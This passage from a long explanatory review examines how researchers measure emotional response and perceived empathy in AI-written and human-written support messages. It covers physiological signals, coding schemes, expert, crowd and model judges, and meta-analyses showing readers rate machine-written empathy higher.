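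Saffaryazdi and colleagues' results show the same limitation. They used software to infer from bodily signals whether a participant's arousal and valence were high or low. With skin conductance alone, its inferences matched the participant's own report 58% of the time for arousal and 53% for valence, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding pulse and brain signals raised these figures to 69% and 57%.

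Arousal isn't a good stand-in for emotional strength either. Argasiński's 20 participants sorted casualties after a simulated bus crash while six upsetting events happened around them. After every event they reported feeling much worse (lower valence), but their ratings of their own arousal hardly changed. A victim's miscarriage lowered valence the most, by 1.72 standard deviations (measured on the individual changes), but produced no detectable change in skin conductance. An explosion raised skin conductance by 1.23 standard deviations. Argasiński concludes that the body responded more to how sudden and striking an event was than to its meaning. In this respect, reading a condolence is much more like witnessing the miscarriage than the explosion, because a text message involves no sudden loud noise.

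The experiment also shows how a poor baseline can create an apparent effect. Five of the six events seemed to raise skin conductance compared with sitting at rest, but only three did compared with equally active moments in the same scenario, and the evidence for one of those was weaker. For Marta, a fair baseline would be reading a dull letter of similar length, because reading anything differs from staring at a blank screen.

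Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. One common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. Suppose four intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds. They differ by 50, −60 and 40, which gives:

RMSSD = √((2,500 + 3,600 + 1,600) / 3) ≈ 51 milliseconds

Researchers often take higher heart rate variability as a sign of calm and good emotional control. But breathing also speeds and slows the heart, so talking can change the result. The recorder can also limit precision. Argasiński's took 100 readings a second, so it could time each beat only to the nearest 10 milliseconds, which is coarse when the differences are a few tens of milliseconds.

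Facial muscle activity can show whether a reaction is pleasant or unpleasant, which skin conductance can't. Small electrodes over the frown muscle above the eyebrow and the smile muscle in the cheek detect contractions, including ones too faint to see. According to *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value*, unpleasant experiences activate the frown muscle and pleasant ones the smile muscle, and the signal is relatively independent of arousal. It can also detect differences that people don't report. In one experiment the paper cites, the smile muscle was more active when people smelled sweat from donors in a good mood, although they couldn't tell it from other sweat. But people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment, and someone moved to tears may frown and smile at once.

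People can be moved at high or low levels of arousal. In *Emotional State of Being Moved Elicited by Films*, Kimura, Haramizu and colleagues (2019) recorded viewers' facial muscle activity, skin conductance and heart activity during films, including one moving film with high arousal and one with low. Viewers' ratings confirmed that both were moving, at the intended intensities. Goosebumps are a more distinctive sign. *Music-Evoked Emotions* describes them as a marker of emotional peaks, which scenes in books can trigger as well as music. Cameras can now detect goosebumps, but many readers will be moved without getting them.

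Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It responds within fractions of a second, but face and jaw movements add electrical noise. Saffaryazdi and colleagues found no EEG difference between their two digital humans and suspected that the participants' talking had hidden one.

Saffaryazdi and colleagues did find differences in the other signals. Participants discussed eight photographs with the digital humans. The empathetic one updated its facial expression every five seconds to mirror the emotion the software had detected, and chose sympathetic replies from a prepared set. With this version, skin-conductance peaks were higher and most measures of heart-rate variability increased. The researchers suggest that people were more engaged and regulated their emotions better. But some participants said the empathetic version was "weird"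 or made them nervous, and nervousness also raises skin conductance. Since the face and the words changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the words.

Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, asked 20 people to do four kinds of task in Microsoft Word, with and without its Copilot assistant. With Copilot, participants reported less mental workload and more enjoyment when answering comprehension questions, planning an event or writing a poem, but not when reflecting on a favourite album or film. A wristband showed no statistically significant change in heart rate, heart-rate variability or skin conductance, so any differences could be due to chance.

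This does little to contradict the digital-human study, because Copilot was a text tool in a sidebar and nobody designed the tasks to be moving. The wristband could also easily have missed a small effect. Device problems and other exclusions left only 14 people, and Russell and colleagues note that the wristband measures heart rate more reliably than skin conductance or the intervals between beats, particularly when the wearer isn't at rest.

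Studies of reading are closer to Marta's situation, although the ones on machine-written text mostly use news. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked the eyes of 34 people as they read articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. When a one-line notice disclosed the use of AI, readers' eyes rested on the page for longer and made more jumps. A more detailed notice didn't have this effect. Prajod and colleagues think the short notice left readers with an unanswered question. Pupil size and self-reported workload didn't differ, so eye movements showed a difference that the ratings didn't. But eye movements only indicate attention, and Marta might linger on a sentence because it touches her or because it is badly written.

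Prajod and colleagues also describe a study in which readers could barely distinguish machine-written from human-written articles, yet a program could predict the source from the readers' gaze and bodily signals. This suggests that readers responded differently to the two kinds of article, though not necessarily with different emotions.

Villalba-Palacin, Franganillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated news consumption*, measured 46 students' skin conductance and found stronger reactions to news written by GPT-4 than to news written by journalists. They describe this as greater emotional reactivity, but skin conductance can't show whether the reaction was alarm, irritation or sympathy.

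The result can also depend on how researchers summarise a signal. In *Moods, Bots, and Bodies*, 30 students wore sensors while brainstorming for 25 minutes with either a teacher or a chatbot. Changes in the signals over the session didn't differ between the groups. But when the researchers added up each signal over the whole session, the chatbot group had more cardiovascular activation. This group also reported more stress and discouragement, which agrees with the totals. Researchers should choose the summary before they see the data, because afterwards they can usually find one that shows a difference.

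### Watching what the reader does

Asking readers to choose between two texts avoids bunched ratings, because they have to prefer one. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 such judgements from 544 people. But choices don't show how strong a preference is or whether either text moved anyone. They can also contradict ratings, as in the experiments described earlier where people chose human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher.

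Other behaviour happens outside the laboratory and so has real consequences for the person, but it usually has several possible explanations. Marta may reply "thank you, that means a lot" out of politeness, or say nothing because she is too upset to type. Someone may return to a chatbot every evening because it helps, because they are lonely or out of habit, and a company that earns money from return visits has a reason to encourage them.

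Readers acting on advice seems the most convincing evidence that a text moved them, at least when the main purpose of the exchange is to give advice. Li and colleagues' coaching trial tested whether empathy affects whether people act on advice. They built three versions of a WhatsApp coach on the same language model, GPT-4o. One was instructed not to express empathy, and a standard version was free to express the model's usual empathy. In the third, an extra program searched each message for cues such as "I could have done better" and chose a type of reply according to how often health professionals had used it for that cue.

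Participants went through all three versions twice, using each for a week at a time, with different starting points. They had a conversation every 48 hours, then reported their recent daily steps and rated the advice. Li and colleagues analysed data from 13 of the 33 people who started, mainly because 16 others left before trying every version.

These users barely noticed the differences in empathy. Their average empathy ratings for the three versions of the coach didn't differ significantly, and some rated the deliberately unempathetic version as the most empathetic. In the exit interviews, one participant "did not really care about it being empathetic". A model judge gave the unempathetic version clearly lower scores, so the versions did differ in wording, but outside raters and recipients often disagree about empathy.

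Step counts rose over the six weeks with all three versions of the chatbot coach. They averaged 4,741 a day with the unempathetic coach, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the most empathetic, with no significant difference. Li and colleagues also compared the start and end of each week. Steps fell by an average of 96 with the unempathetic coach and rose by 82 and 99 with the other two, but the uncertainty around each figure was more than 800 steps. Accountability may explain the general increase, as one participant felt "pressured to do something" because the chatbot would ask again.

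People's reported intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, did develop more favourably over time with the most empathetic version than with the unempathetic one. The advantage for each was 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, which would add up to a little under half a point over six weeks. Both results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a study that tested many outcomes.

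Of the 18 participants who dropped out, nine had last talked to the unempathetic coach, six to the standard one and three to the most empathetic. With so few dropouts, chance could easily produce this split.

The trial therefore offers weak evidence that empathy helps motivation and no evidence that it made people walk more, though with 13 people it could have missed a useful effect. Even the steps were self-reported, so this measure of behaviour depended on participants' honesty and record-keeping. Data directly from a phone or pedometer would have been better. Li and colleagues also could not treat people's return to the chat as a sign of attachment, because they sent reminders and paid participants.

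### Why more readers can't make up for too few messages

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots writes more comforting condolences. Each chatbot writes ten messages, and a separate group of 1,000 people rates each set, one message per person. The test has 2,000 readers but only 20 messages.

But the developer wants to know about all the condolences the chatbots might write, and has only ten from each, some of which will be unusually good or bad. Suppose the true difference between the chatbots is 0.3 points, messages from one chatbot vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and readers of the same message vary with a standard deviation of 1. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances of 0.25 for messages and 1 for readers.

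The standard error is the typical distance between the difference measured in a study and the true one. Message variance shrinks with the number of messages and reader variance with the number of ratings. The factor of 2 is there because both chatbots' averages are uncertain:

standard error = √(2 × (0.25/10 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.23

A developer who ignores the messages treats all 1,000 ratings as independent samples of the chatbot's writing:

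standard error = √(2 × 1.25/1,000) = 0.05

A measured difference of 0.3 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero by the first calculation, and researchers normally want about two. It is six by the second calculation, which makes the difference look beyond doubt. The second calculation would be correct if each of the 1,000 people had rated a different message.

The mistake would also lead the developer to announce a significant difference about two times in three even if the two chatbots were equally good, because one happened to produce a better batch of ten.

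Recruiting ten times as many readers hardly helps, since 10,000 ratings for each chatbot lower the standard error only from 0.228 to 0.224. Spreading the original 1,000 ratings over 100 messages lowers it to 0.08. The developer can also have both chatbots answer the same set of bereaved people, which removes the variation that arises because some situations are easier to write about than others.

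*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* adjusted its standard errors because each reader made about 20 judgements. That is sensible, but it doesn't account for many readers judging the same excerpt. A statistical model can account for differences both between readers and between excerpts, provided that the study has enough excerpts to estimate how much they differ.

The smaller standard error is roughly right for the narrower question of how these particular messages compare. If a funeral home has ten fixed messages from each chatbot and will only ever send those, it doesn't matter how the chatbots' other messages would have scored.

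## Whose judgement of empathy should count?

Four kinds of judge could rate the colleague's condolence for empathy: Marta, crowdworkers (people who rate texts online for small payments), experts trained in supportive communication, and a model. A well-prompted model can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. But expert ratings can be poor predictors of what recipients report, so a model that agrees with experts may still be wrong about how Marta felt.

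### Coding the condolence

Outside judges usually work with a coding scheme, a fixed list of questions about the message. One widely used scheme is EPITOME, which Ashish Sharma and his co-authors published in 2020 for replies to people who post about their troubles online. A rater scores three things from 0 (absent) through 1 (weak) to 2 (strong):

- Emotional reactions are expressions of warmth, compassion or concern.
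- Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the person is feeling and going through.
- Explorations are attempts to find out more about it.

In the colleague's condolence, "I'm so sorry about your father" openly expresses compassion, so a rater would probably give it 2 for emotional reactions. The line about the quiet house shows some understanding of Marta's situation but doesn't name her loneliness, so one rater might give it 1 for interpretations and another might give it 2. The message contains no question, so it gets 0 for explorations.

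Adding "How are you sleeping?" would raise the last score, but it might oblige Marta to answer a colleague she would rather not talk to. People who post on a support forum usually want a conversation, whereas Marta hadn't written to anyone. The scheme also has no category for practical help, so a message offering to take Marta's Thursday shift would get little credit for the offer.

### What experts and models agree on

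Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowdworkers and models on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. They took 50 conversations from each of four collections, each with its own scheme:

- EPITOME has the three questions above.
- Empathetic Dialogues has one question about empathy, one about relevance and one about fluency.
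- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, mostly about how a reply would make the person feel.
- Lend an Ear has six, about habits such as validating emotions or giving unasked-for advice.

Two senior communication professors and a junior scholar, all co-authors of the paper, each answered every question about the conversations in its collection, producing 3,150 expert ratings. Three models produced another 3,150, and crowdworkers had supplied 2,844. The table shows weighted kappa for some of the 21 questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model.

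| Question | Among experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations (EPITOME) | .76 | .76 | .51 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | .77 | .74 | .34 |
| Encouraging the person to say more (Lend an Ear) | .69 | .86 | .43 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | .29 | .59 | .37 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | .43 | .59 | .14 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | .49 | .17 | .12 |
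| Median of all 21 questions | .58 | .60 | .33 |

The experts agreed most about behaviour they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and much less about whether a reply communicated understanding, which they had to infer. The 0 for explorations is therefore the most reliable of the three scores for Marta's condolence, and the score for interpretations is the least reliable.

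More training may improve agreement. Kumar and colleagues' experts received only a brief overview of each scheme. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared a model with psychology students who had trained on a coding scheme. Of the four aspects of empathy in that study, interpretations had the highest agreement, with an intraclass correlation of .75.

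The medians of .58 and .60 don't show that the model is better than an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with each other in pairs, but compared the model with the median of all three, which is steadier than any one person's ratings. The model's prompt also gave it guidance on empathic communication and three example conversations with experts' scores. So the result shows that a model can apply these experts' standards once somebody has explained them.

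The clearest exception was whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions, where none of the three models reached a kappa above .17 with the experts. This question matters more than most to a developer who wants to catch harmful replies. Kappa can be unstable when a behaviour is rare, so a larger sample of dismissive replies might give a different figure. Until someone collects one, there is little reason to trust a model to judge dismissal.

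Agreement also depends on the model and the prompt. In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote speeches in which a doctor gives a patient a diagnosis, and then both models rated the speeches from 1 to 3. Their ratings correlated below .5. GPT-4o also rated its own speeches as more empathic than four human raters did, while Claude's ratings of the same speeches didn't differ reliably from the human ones. The human comparison was small and the raters came from the research team, but the result is a reason not to let a model rate its own writing.

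Many of the questions in Kumar and colleagues' study measured nearly the same thing. The variance inflation factor, or VIF, expresses how well the answers to the other questions in a scheme predict the answers to one of them:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variance that the other answers explain, so a VIF above 10 means that they explain more than 90%. The experts' ratings had VIFs above 10 on all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and on eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. An expert who thought that a reply would make someone feel "seen" nearly always thought that it would make them feel "accepted" too. If one chatbot beats another on eight of these scores, that is much weaker evidence than wins on eight independent measures.

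Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They also disagreed with one another about basic matters. Four of them read the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" in four different ways. One thought it brushed the person's feelings aside, while the others thought it showed understanding, accepted those feelings or invited the person to say more. The experts called it dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. EPITOME's crowdworkers were less consistent than the experts even after up to an hour of training.

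### What the recipients reported

All these comparisons treat the experts as the standard. The 50 conversations from Perceived Empathy have a second possible standard, the recipients' own ratings. Each recipient had recorded a spoken account of a complicated personal situation, received a written reply from a stranger, and rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

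Across these six questions, the crowd's median agreement with the recipients was .33. The experts' was .11.

On the same six questions, the model's median agreement was .60 with the experts and only about .10 with the crowd. It had evidently learned to rate as the experts did. Like the experts' ratings, its ratings may well have differed from the recipients', but Kumar and colleagues didn't compare the two.

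For these six questions, the experts had to estimate how far reading the reply would make the person feel understood, validated and so on. They may have predicted other people's feelings badly, or they may have slipped into judging the reply's quality, which is easier for an expert. Quality can differ from the feeling that recipients report. Marta might give a clumsy message a 7 because this colleague has never said anything personal to her before, but an expert who sees only the message would mark it down.

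The low figure could also come from how people used the scale. The recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that some of them wanted to be nice. When ratings bunch at the top, little real variation remains for another judge to match. Weighted kappa also penalises a difference in overall level. Suppose experts rate three replies 2, 3 and 4, and the recipients rate them 5, 6 and 7. Both put the replies in the same order, and the correlation is 1. But each pair of ratings differs by 3, an average squared difference of 9, and pairing the ratings at random would give 10.33:

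weighted kappa = 1 − 9/10.33 ≈ .13

A crowd that rated the replies 4, 5 and 6 would score .57 despite ordering them no better than the experts did. The crowd's lead in the real data could therefore come entirely from rating as generously as the recipients did, a possibility Kumar and colleagues raise.

Recomputing the agreement as a correlation would be an easy check. If the experts then agreed with recipients as closely as the crowd did, the gap was mostly a difference in how generously the two groups rate. A new study could let each recipient read several replies and choose the one that made them feel most understood. It could also ask the experts to judge separately how skilful the reply is and how the recipient will feel, to see whether their answers differ. And it should ask recipients to rate the same reply again the next day, because if a recipient's two ratings hardly agree, no outside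 judge can be expected to match either closely.

### Recipients in longer conversations

Research on counselling already offers correlations. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 793 text-based sessions from a Chinese online counselling platform. After each 50-minute session, the client rated the "working alliance", which consists of agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy, and the personal bond. For most sessions, the counsellor also filled in a nearly identical questionnaire. The working alliance differs from perceived empathy, and the bond is closer to connection.

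| Judge | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own counsellor | .30 | .30 | .22 |
| GPT-4o, reading the transcript | .43 | .48 | .37 |
| CARE, a model trained on client ratings | .52 | .50 | .46 |

The figures are correlations with the clients' ratings, so generous scoring can't explain why the counsellors' correlations are so low. The counsellors were professionals who had taken part in the conversation. But they rated the alliance from their own side, and might have come closer if asked to guess the client's answers.

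CARE started as a small general-purpose model whose correlations were only .24, .36 and .26. Li and colleagues trained it on clients' scores and written reasons for each score, which GPT-4o drafted and experts revised. Training on the scores alone produced most of the improvement. A developer can therefore bring a model judge closer to recipients' ratings by training it on them.

The results slightly overstate CARE's performance, because the researchers chose the best version of the model using the same sessions they report results for. CARE was also better at ranking sessions than at predicting scores. Its average squared error for goals was 1.00, compared with about 1.04 for giving every session the overall average. In one session the client arrived late and left early, but CARE inferred a high level of respect from the polite wording.

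Chatbot users' ratings of empathy are also hard to predict. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a technology company talked to chatbots about their own work and personal problems and rated the empathy of each reply. GPT-4o read 672 of these conversations and estimated the user's average rating for each. Its estimates had a rank correlation of .37 with the real ratings and were correct on a five-point scale 49% of the time. Users gave 47% of the conversations the top score, "very good", so a program that always gave that score would have been right almost as often.

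The users' comments help to explain the difficulty. One user took a disclaimer that some examples were "simplified" as a sign that the chatbot had considered the request from several sides, but most outside raters would probably have skipped over the disclaimer. Another felt heard because the chatbot remembered that they sometimes cut the dog's walk short. A single poor reply was also associated with a much lower rating for the whole conversation, about two thirds of a point after adjusting for other factors.

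Outsiders have similar trouble identifying what writers feel. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* used 729 social media posts from 123 people, who ticked the emotions each of their own posts expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six human annotators and five models then did the same.

Agreement with the authors' labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to .45 across emotions. The median was .32 for the models, .28 for annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and about .24 for annotators who differed on at least two of these. For grief and sadness, however, the similar annotators did as well as the models or better. Someone of Marta's age and background might therefore judge her grief at least as well as a model does.

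The authors had labelled the emotion expressed in their posts, not their private feelings, but that emotion often did not show in the text. One wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and ticked love, excitement and optimism.

### When recipients miss something

Recipients' ratings can also be wrong, for instance because some people click without reading. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, using essays by people who had read news about someone's suffering and rated how sympathetic, moved or tender they felt. Whenever a writer's rating differed from a language model's by more than a set amount, the researchers replaced it with the model's rating in their training data. A smaller program trained on the altered ratings predicted other writers' unaltered ratings better than one trained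 on the originals, which suggests that some of the originals were careless.

But the same rule would also replace honest but unusual ratings. If Marta felt nothing when she read a message that moves most people, her rating would look like an error and the model's would replace it.

A recipient can also accurately report how a reply made them feel but overlook something else about it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Two newer model judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, scored how far each reply soothed the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the person's version of it. On 60 replies, each model's kappa with the average of two clinically trained raters was between .63 and .72. The two raters agreed with each other at only .40 on endorsement,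 so their average is a weak standard for that score.

A majority of untrained raters spotted endorsement in only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. The untrained raters also found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed more.

Suppose Marta tells a chatbot that her brother left all the caring to her because he never loved their father. A reply that agrees may make her feel deeply understood, but may also make it harder for her to speak to him at the funeral. Her rating would accurately reflect the first effect but would not measure the second. Chi and colleagues didn't measure such consequences, and their untrained raters were judging replies to other people, so it is unclear how often recipients overlook endorsement of their own views.

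The right judge therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. In the coaching trial described earlier, a model judge found differences in empathy between the chatbots, but users barely noticed them. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary users' empathy ratings alone may not be a reliable way to assess a chatbot. That is fair for checking whether a chatbot used empathic wording. But if the developer wants to know whether users perceived empathy, a model judge's higher score doesn't override the users' own ratings.

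## Why do readers rate machine-written support as more empathic?

Readers usually rate machine-written supportive messages as more empathic than human-written ones when they don't know who wrote them. The best-supported explanation is that models use a few standard supportive techniques almost every time, while people use them less regularly. Comparing models with hurried or untrained people makes the gap look larger. Nearly all the ratings are of a single message or a short chat, though, and part of the appeal fades in some studies that last for weeks.

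### How large is the difference?

The psychologist Desmond Ong and his co-authors reviewed 23 studies for *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). According to APS Observer's *Teaching* column, researchers most often collected human and machine replies to descriptions of people in trouble, then asked a separate group how empathic the replies seemed.

*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* pools results from this literature. Emma Gueorguieva and her co-authors report in its companion paper, *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, that all 19 effects favoured the machine-written replies, with a pooled Hedges' g of 0.54. At that size, a randomly chosen machine-written reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

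In health care the gap looks larger. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared chatbots with clinicians, and 13 of them favoured a chatbot. They could pool the results of 13 studies of ChatGPT, including one that favoured the clinicians. The standardised difference was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which means that the ChatGPT reply would be rated more empathic than the clinician's in about 73% of pairs.

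The results ranged from −0.99, where dermatologists outscored ChatGPT, to 2.08, for replies to patients' complaints. About 97% of the variation reflects differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average of 0.87 is a poor predictor of the result at any particular clinic.

The human writers included surgeons, cancer specialists, reception nurses and patient relations officers. Most were answering medical questions, not consoling anyone. None of the raters had asked the questions themselves. Some were clinicians or medical students, and others were laypeople or patients standing in for the person who asked.

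Eight of the 15 studies measured empathy with a single five-point question, and the wording varied. Raters judged how "empathetic or friendly" the reply was in one study, and its "empathy or bedside manner" in another. Only one study used an established questionnaire, with ten questions. That study found a difference of 0.15, the smallest of those in ChatGPT's favour. But it covered emails from only four patients, too few to show that better questionnaires would shrink the gap.

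### How a message becomes a string of letters

Ratings show that readers prefer the machine's wording, but not what they like about it. Gueorguieva and colleagues therefore analysed the wording of replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290 replies, and three models each replied to every post. Human coders then labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics.

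| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Voices their own reaction |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings |
| Validation | V | Treats the feelings as normal or justified |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's strength or worth |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see the situation |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do |
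| Information | I | Gives facts or points to a service |
| Self-disclosure | | Mentions a similar experience of their own |
| Assistance | | Offers to help in person |
| Questioning | | Asks about the person's situation or feelings |

Suppose Marta tells a chatbot that her father has died and that she can't sleep because the house is so quiet. It replies: "I'm so sorry (X). You've lost your father, and now the silence keeps you awake (P). Anyone would find that hard (V). You could leave the radio on at night (A). The hospital runs a free bereavement group (I). You'll get through this (E)." The reply becomes the string XPVAIE. Two pieces of advice in a row would still count as one A.

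Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for a pattern that fitted as many of the models' strings as possible. The version for the opening of a reply is:

^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+

The ^ marks the start of the message. A question mark makes the item before it optional, a plus sign means "one or more", and square brackets mean "any of these". So the reply may open with an emotional expression. It must then paraphrase or validate at least once, may add sympathy or praise, and must then offer advice, information or more paraphrasing.

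In Marta's reply, the pattern matches X, then PV, then AI. That covers five of the six letters (83%), all but the final E. The full pattern, which adds further rounds of encouragement and advice, would cover the whole reply.

A friend might have written: "I slept badly for months after my mother died. Have you eaten today? I'll come round on Thursday." This message begins with self-disclosure, so it fails to match at the first letter.

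The researchers had searched for the pattern in these same replies, so a good fit is weaker evidence. They therefore tested it on replies that newer versions of the three models wrote to 1,000 other posts. For comparison, they used the top-voted human comment on each post if it had at least 100 words. This time a model assigned the letters, and its labels agreed only moderately with human coding (an average F1 of .70).

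| Writer | Replies that match the opening pattern | Replies that match the full pattern | Share of a matching reply that the full pattern covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
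| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

The pattern held up well for the new models, though less well for Qwen3. Some people write this way too, particularly those with psychology training, but few Reddit commenters do.

In the first set of replies, none from the three models disclosed a personal experience, whereas 17% of the psychology graduates' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments did. Only 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 11% of Llama 3.1's and 1% of Qwen2.5's contained a question. Offers of personal help were about as rare.

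The instructions may partly explain this. The researchers asked the human writers to reply as a close friend and the models to reply as a "peer supporter" in 100 to 150 words. A close friend has more reason than a peer supporter to mention her own mother or offer to come round. Questions had little use because nobody was going to answer them.

### Is it the technique?

Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that AI "has learned all the right things to say". Counselling courses routinely teach paraphrasing and validating, and a model does both consistently at any time of day.

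The ratings fit this account. Raters who didn't know the source gave all three models in the first set higher empathy scores than the psychology graduates, with d between 0.37 and 0.45. But this compares only four kinds of writer, which differed in more than their use of the pattern. A better test would compare the human replies with each other. About 117 of the 290 matched the full pattern, and if readers like the technique, those should have scored higher than the rest. An even better test would compare ratings of the same reply written with and without the paraphrase.

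Some experimental evidence suggests that technique raises ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which an AI editor suggested changes to peer supporters' messages. Supporters who had the editor wrote messages that scored as more empathic than those of a control group.

Part of the advantage may also come from models not shifting the focus to themselves, a habit that Kumar and colleagues counted as making support fail in the study of consoling described earlier. A model that never mentions losing a parent of its own avoids this mistake, but it also can't comfort readers by sharing a similar loss, which some of them will miss.

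### Is it the length?

A long message may look like more effort, and readers may take effort as a sign of care. Length does seem to matter in medicine. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT answered patients' questions about breast reconstruction in full and in brief. The full answers scored clearly higher for empathy than those of surgeons and other clinicians, but the difference between the brief answers and the clinicians' could have been due to chance.

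Length can't be the whole explanation, however. The psychology graduates wrote 234 words on average, the same as GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 wrote 147 and Qwen2.5 wrote 166, yet both scored higher than the graduates, and Qwen2.5 had the highest average score of all.

Counting repeated uses, the models averaged between 6.6 and 7.1 tactics per hundred words, compared with 5.2 for the graduates. This suggests that length matters mainly because it leaves room for these tactics. A doctor who answers in twenty words has little room to restate the patient's worry, call it understandable and say what to do about the swelling.

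Low effort by the human writers doesn't seem to explain the gap in ratings either. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that offering people incentives to write better replies doesn't narrow it.

### Is it an average of many people?

The psychologist Mark Thornton's *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) offers a deflationary explanation, comparing machine-written empathy to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 1906, the statistician Francis Galton studied hundreds of guesses of an animal's weight made at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight.

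If independent guesses have a typical error of s and no shared bias, the average of n guesses has a typical error of s/√n. If a hundred such guesses are each off by about 50 kilograms, their average is typically off by about 5. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the guesses share, just as pooling word-list scores doesn't remove an error common to all of them.

When people try to console someone, one talks about his own father, another gives advice too soon, and a third sounds brisk. A model that learns from all of them picks up mostly what they have in common, which Thornton describes as wearing off the sharp edges of individual replies. He concludes that readers are getting "a synthesis of human empathy" and nothing superhuman.

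This is an analogy, since a language model predicts likely words rather than averaging condolences, but some of the evidence fits. The three models in the first set used the ten tactics in almost the same order of frequency as the psychology graduates did, with correlations from .94 to .98, but their replies varied much less.

Averaging alone doesn't easily explain why the models' replies differ so much from the Reddit comments. Only 12% of the comments matched the pattern of opening with a paraphrase and validation, against 62% to 88% of the newer models' replies to the same posts. A model that only averaged human writing shouldn't open this way so much more often than people do, so something must also select which human habits it keeps. The request for empathy in the prompt does some of this, and developers probably do more when they train models on people's preferences between replies.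 Averaging may explain why the replies are so even, but selection is needed to explain why they are good.

Thornton's account also suggests that a model should beat the typical person more easily than the best one. To test this, a researcher could collect twenty human replies to the same post, pick the highest-rated, and have new raters compare it with the model's reply. New raters are necessary because the chosen reply's original rating will be partly due to luck.

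### Are the humans too easy to beat?

Two studies found the same average for the machine on a five-point empathy scale. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes one in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real patient questions. ChatGPT-4 averaged 4.18 and physicians averaged 2.70. In the Reddit study, GPT-4 Turbo also averaged 4.18, but the psychology graduates averaged 3.71. The texts and raters differed, so the match proves little, but it shows how much the size of an "AI advantage" can depend on which people the machine is compared with.

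The clinicians also often lacked information they would normally have. They were replying to their own patients with the records to hand in only two of Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies. The difference was 0.48 in favour of ChatGPT in one and 0.99 in favour of the dermatologists in the other, both less favourable to the machine than the average.

Better-prepared people still score lower, though. The University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* reports that ChatGPT outscored professionals trained to empathise with people in need. In Howcroft and colleagues' review, licensed mental health professionals did no better than the average clinician, scoring 0.97 below ChatGPT. Weak comparators therefore explain some of the very large effects in medicine, but not why ChatGPT scores higher.

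These studies lack a human writer who knows the recipient. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* compares AI with human strangers and does not test how AI would compare with someone close to the recipient. A sister, for example, would have an advantage over a crisis responder if she knew that the recipient hates the phrase "passed away."

### When the recipient does the rating

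Shi and colleagues had people rate their own conversations. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Regardless of that choice, the researchers randomly assigned each person a partner, told them which kind it was, and had the two chat for five minutes. The analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

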